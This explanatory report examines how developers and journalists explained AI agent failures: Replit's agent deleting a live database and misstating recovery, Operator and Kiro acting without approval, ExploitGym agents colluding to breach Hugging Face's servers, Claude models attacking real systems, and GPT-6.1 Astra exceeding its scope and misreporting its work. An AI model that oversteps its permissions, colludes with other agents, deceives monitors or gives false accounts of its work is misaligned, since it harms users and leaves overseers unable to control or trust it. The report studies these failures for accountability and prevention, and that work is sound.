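Forgetting can't explain those names, because the agent had just written that it had none. The cart script is harder to judge from the conversation alone, since the agent might have invented it once and then kept its later answers consistent with it. Andon's staff could have asked fresh copies of the agent the same question. If each copy described a different script, or most denied having one, the original claim would look more like an erratic invention. If every copy claimed to have a script, that would suggest a systematic cause, such as a tendency to please whoever is asking. Andon says nearly all the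 deception it found involved making something up to please a customer.

The distinction affects what a deployer should do. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that the money is on its way when it has sent nothing. If it forgot to check, the shop can require it to look up the payment before it replies. If it makes things up to keep customers happy, it might falsely claim to have done so, so the shop's software should compare the reply with the payment record before the customer sees it.

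## How have real agent failures been explained?

After a real failure, outsiders can seldom rerun the task or read the full record, so they mostly depend on the company that built or ran the agent for an explanation. That company has the evidence but also a reputation to protect. In six cases from 2025 and 2026, companies variously blamed the agent's permissions, the agent itself and the people supervising it. In one case, the developer later withdrew its first explanation.

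### Replit's database and Operator's eggs

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with the coding agent from Replit, a programming platform. The agent could change his live database, but he had declared a code freeze and told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). It deleted the database anyway. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025).

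The agent gave the first explanation. In messages quoted by Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and had destroyed months of work. These messages are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true. This agent also overstated the damage. Lemkin suspected that it had either invented its claim about recovery or not known the options, and its messages aren't enough to tell which.

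Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead said the deletion "should never be possible", which puts the fault in the agent's access to live data.

Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, also skipped an approval step in 2025. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Fowler recalls giving it his logins for grocery services without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator bought eggs through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43. OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, had said Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order.

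OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The request may have been slightly ambiguous, because Fowler had also told Operator that it could add more eggs on another site to check the final price, though that did not give it permission to buy them.

Replit attributed its agent's failure to the access the agent had, while OpenAI attributed a very similar failure to the agent itself. Both systems seem to have relied on the agent to request approval. Software that blocked data deletions and orders until a user approved them would have stopped either agent.

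### Kiro and the AWS disruption

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about which kind of explanation fits a failure involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, customers in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The newspaper reported in 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Standard's account of the story, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that the company's AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes.

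Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. An AWS spokesperson said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action and that users decide what it may do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

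The two accounts of the December event conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon did not deny the newspaper's report that Kiro deleted the environment, but explained that a misconfigured role had made the deletion possible. That doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete it. Gizmodo similarly objected that an agent made the error, even if a person could have made the same one.

Amazon could test whether a competent engineer would have done the same by giving Kiro and several engineers the same fault to fix in a copy of the system. Its internal report might contain an answer, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published it and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

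Accounts of a second incident also differ. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports an earlier Amazon comment that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that there was one. Both statements could be true if the incident affected only internal systems.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were allowed to attack that software, but not to use the internet or communicate with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared a message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code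 on 41 of its production servers and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in late July, was that the agents had no malicious intent and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. METR's investigators, who worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had got the flag by the intended route.

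OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the route. The attack therefore could not have improved the agents' scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms.

OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, but it also describes the agents' mistaken reasoning about the scorer. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, but that difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them, and a way to report an impossible task might have done more. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

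METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway because they expected it to help the group, so unclear instructions do not fully explain their behaviour. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly took part and a few refused.

OpenAI blames both its models and its own setup. It found that one training run had increasingly rewarded agents for probing their surroundings in forbidden ways. It had also run the test without the safeguards that protect its public products. When it later repeated the test on the same model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The model's bad behaviour and the unsafe setup are therefore better seen as parts of one explanation than as competing explanations.

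Others blame supervision. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warnings. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in its blog post of the same day.

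### Anthropic's two explanations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had permission to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions set no limits on where they could search and wrongly told them that they had no internet access.

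The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.
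- An internal research model broke into one company's application, realised that the company was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, and the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped.

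In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now blames the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Readers could make the same mistake with the Replit agent if they conclude that it panicked based only on its own account.

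The new explanation rests mainly on reruns in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole cause. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that clearer instructions would have helped. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop, which had seemed encouraging in July, may have been luck.

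A separate incident also counts against misconfiguration as a full explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The second explanation is better supported than the first, but it is incomplete. Anthropic found no single root cause in Mythos 5's training and says its evidence about the model's internal state is weak. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

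### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after finding faults in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation or for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model continued with a task without asking for permission, or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

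This explanation puts the fault in the agent. Jain also told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up early. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also extremely persistent. Training that makes an agent complete more tasks can apparently make it less reliable in another respect.

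Press accounts describe the tests only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how often the model exceeded its scope or whether its "deceptive" reports of its work were deliberate, invented or careless. The closest published figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It sometimes did this even after testers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. The Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

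### What the developers changed

We can partly check a developer's explanation of a failure by looking at what the developer changed afterward. A company has no obvious reason to retrain its agent if it blames only permissions, and it should do more than correct a setting if it blames the agent.

| Case | Changes to the agent | Changes to its permissions or surroundings | Changes to supervision or recovery | Source |
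|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None named | Separate development and live databases; a mode for planning only | Easier restoration of data | Fortune |
| Operator | Better detection of ambiguous requests | None named | Stricter confirmation requirements | The Washington Post |
| Kiro | None named | None described in detail | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems | Amazon |
| Hugging Face | Training to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions | More isolated test environments and less internet access | Monitoring of models' reasoning, with alerts to staff | OpenAI |
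| Claude tests | More alignment training; fewer training tasks that reward misbehaviour | Hardened test environments; requirements for outside testers | Monitors that block attempts to leave the test environment | Anthropic |

OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour, use further training to reward the right behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

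Amazon's response is consistent with its claim that AI was not at fault. But peer review also catches an agent's bad decisions, so Amazon would have had reason to introduce it even if AI was at fault.

### Who gains from each explanation

To call a failure "user error" or "misconfiguration" is to blame it on permissions. If that is right, the company can correct the setting and leave the agent as autonomous as before, without first showing that it has become more reliable. This suits supporters of autonomy-first and companies that sell agents. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and had set a target of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon's interest is a good reason to ask for the evidence, though it doesn't make the explanation false.

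The explanation is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if Amazon's engineers can misconfigure access for Amazon's own agent, less expert customers probably will too. An agent that is safe only when every setting is right is not very robust. Anthropic now accepts this, and says Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail.

Explanations such as "deception" and "exceeding scope" blame the agent. They favour reliability-first, because the same agent might find another way round a corrected setting. Blaming the agent hurts a developer more, at least at first. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and Anthropic had to retract an account that was more favourable to it. Statements against a company's own interest deserve somewhat more trust. But blaming the agent can also protect whoever gave it too much access, and a developer can gain a reputation for candour. OpenAI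 calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world and predicts that other companies' models will soon be as capable. That may well be true, but it also makes one company's failure look like an industry-wide problem.

Blaming supervision doesn't clearly favour either order, since both depend on staff who notice failures and act on them. The Hugging Face and Claude incidents happened during pre-release tests that developers use to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Claude runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person intervening between actions. So the developers had already given the agents a good deal of autonomy to find out what they could do. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of reliability-first working as intended, since OpenAI found the problem in testing and withheld the model.

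Either tighter permissions or a better-behaved agent would probably have prevented the harm in the first five cases. A developer that blames only the permissions or only the agent's behavior is partly choosing which one it would rather fix.

### Why incidents cannot give failure rates

Incident reports rarely say how many comparable attempts went well, and their count of failures is usually incomplete.

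Anthropic's figures show how much a failure rate depends on which attempts are counted. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. After its first report, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving one more run, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a vast number of transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to cybersecurity, not because the models had become thousands of times safer.

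Neither figure estimates how often a model misbehaves when it faces an impossible task and an open connection. When Anthropic simulated those conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The 82% is not a rate for ordinary use, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice.

It is also unclear how to count the failures in the Hugging Face attack. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but well over half of those that used the message board. They persuaded, helped and copied one another, so they were not 700 independent failures. But counting them as one failure would hide how readily most of the agents on the message board joined the attack.

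There is no public count of uneventful runs for Replit, Operator or Kiro. The AI Incident Database's entry for the egg purchase is based on a single report, although OpenAI's word "occasionally" implies that Operator had skipped other confirmations. Suppose two shopping agents each appear once in such a database, and only one failure in 100 is reported. Each has then failed about 100 times. If one made 1,000 purchases and the other a million, their failure rates are 10% and 0.01%.

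Reporting is also selective. Fowler writes for a newspaper, and Lemkin posted his screenshots on X. A less prominent customer might just have asked for a refund. Failures that nobody notices never get reported, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. Companies that search harder will also find more failures, so a company that never looks would have a cleaner record. OpenAI's later reviews found more than 50 instances of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites, according to Engadget.

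The causes recorded in a database can be out of date. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 1 September, attributes the Claude incidents to misconfigured test environments. Anyone who used this entry to count causes would classify the incidents as permissions failures.

Incidents are still good evidence that a failure is possible, and sometimes of how it happens. To estimate how often it happens, a deployer needs a test with a known number of runs, such as the AI Security Institute's simulations, or a complete log of its own agent's work.

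### What a useful report would contain

METR published the most developed proposal for investigating such failures in July 2026, as a list of questions for outside investigators. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search training data for earlier examples. For a deeper inquiry, researchers could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

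METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. Three people spent six days on site and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI also excluded three of METR's usual questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, though nearly all its data came from the later week. Both periods exclude the first warnings in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

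The agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Agreements like these depend on the developer's consent, which may be why public officials have begun to press for more information. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for further details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

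A company that deploys an agent could not carry out most of METR's programme, but it could write a much better report than the public has on the Kiro incident. The report would begin with the agent's exact instructions, the permissions the company intended it to have, and the permissions it actually had. Amazon attributes the incident entirely to the difference between the intended and actual permissions, so that difference should be the easiest part to document.

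The report would then give the sequence of actions and approvals, keeping the agent's stated reasons separate because they can mislead a reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it could read that reasoning, which led it to conclude that nothing was real.

The report would next need reruns with the correct permissions and with clearer instructions, and a comparison with competent people. To give a failure rate, it would also need the number of comparable runs, a description of how the company searched them, and an estimate of how many failures the search missed. It should include near misses, such as a deletion that a reviewer blocked, because these show what the agent would have done without the reviewer.

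Finally, it would record who saw a warning and what they did about it, what the company changed, and how the changed agent performed in the same situation. Amazon has announced peer review for access to live systems but has not published how often Kiro would still propose deleting the environment.
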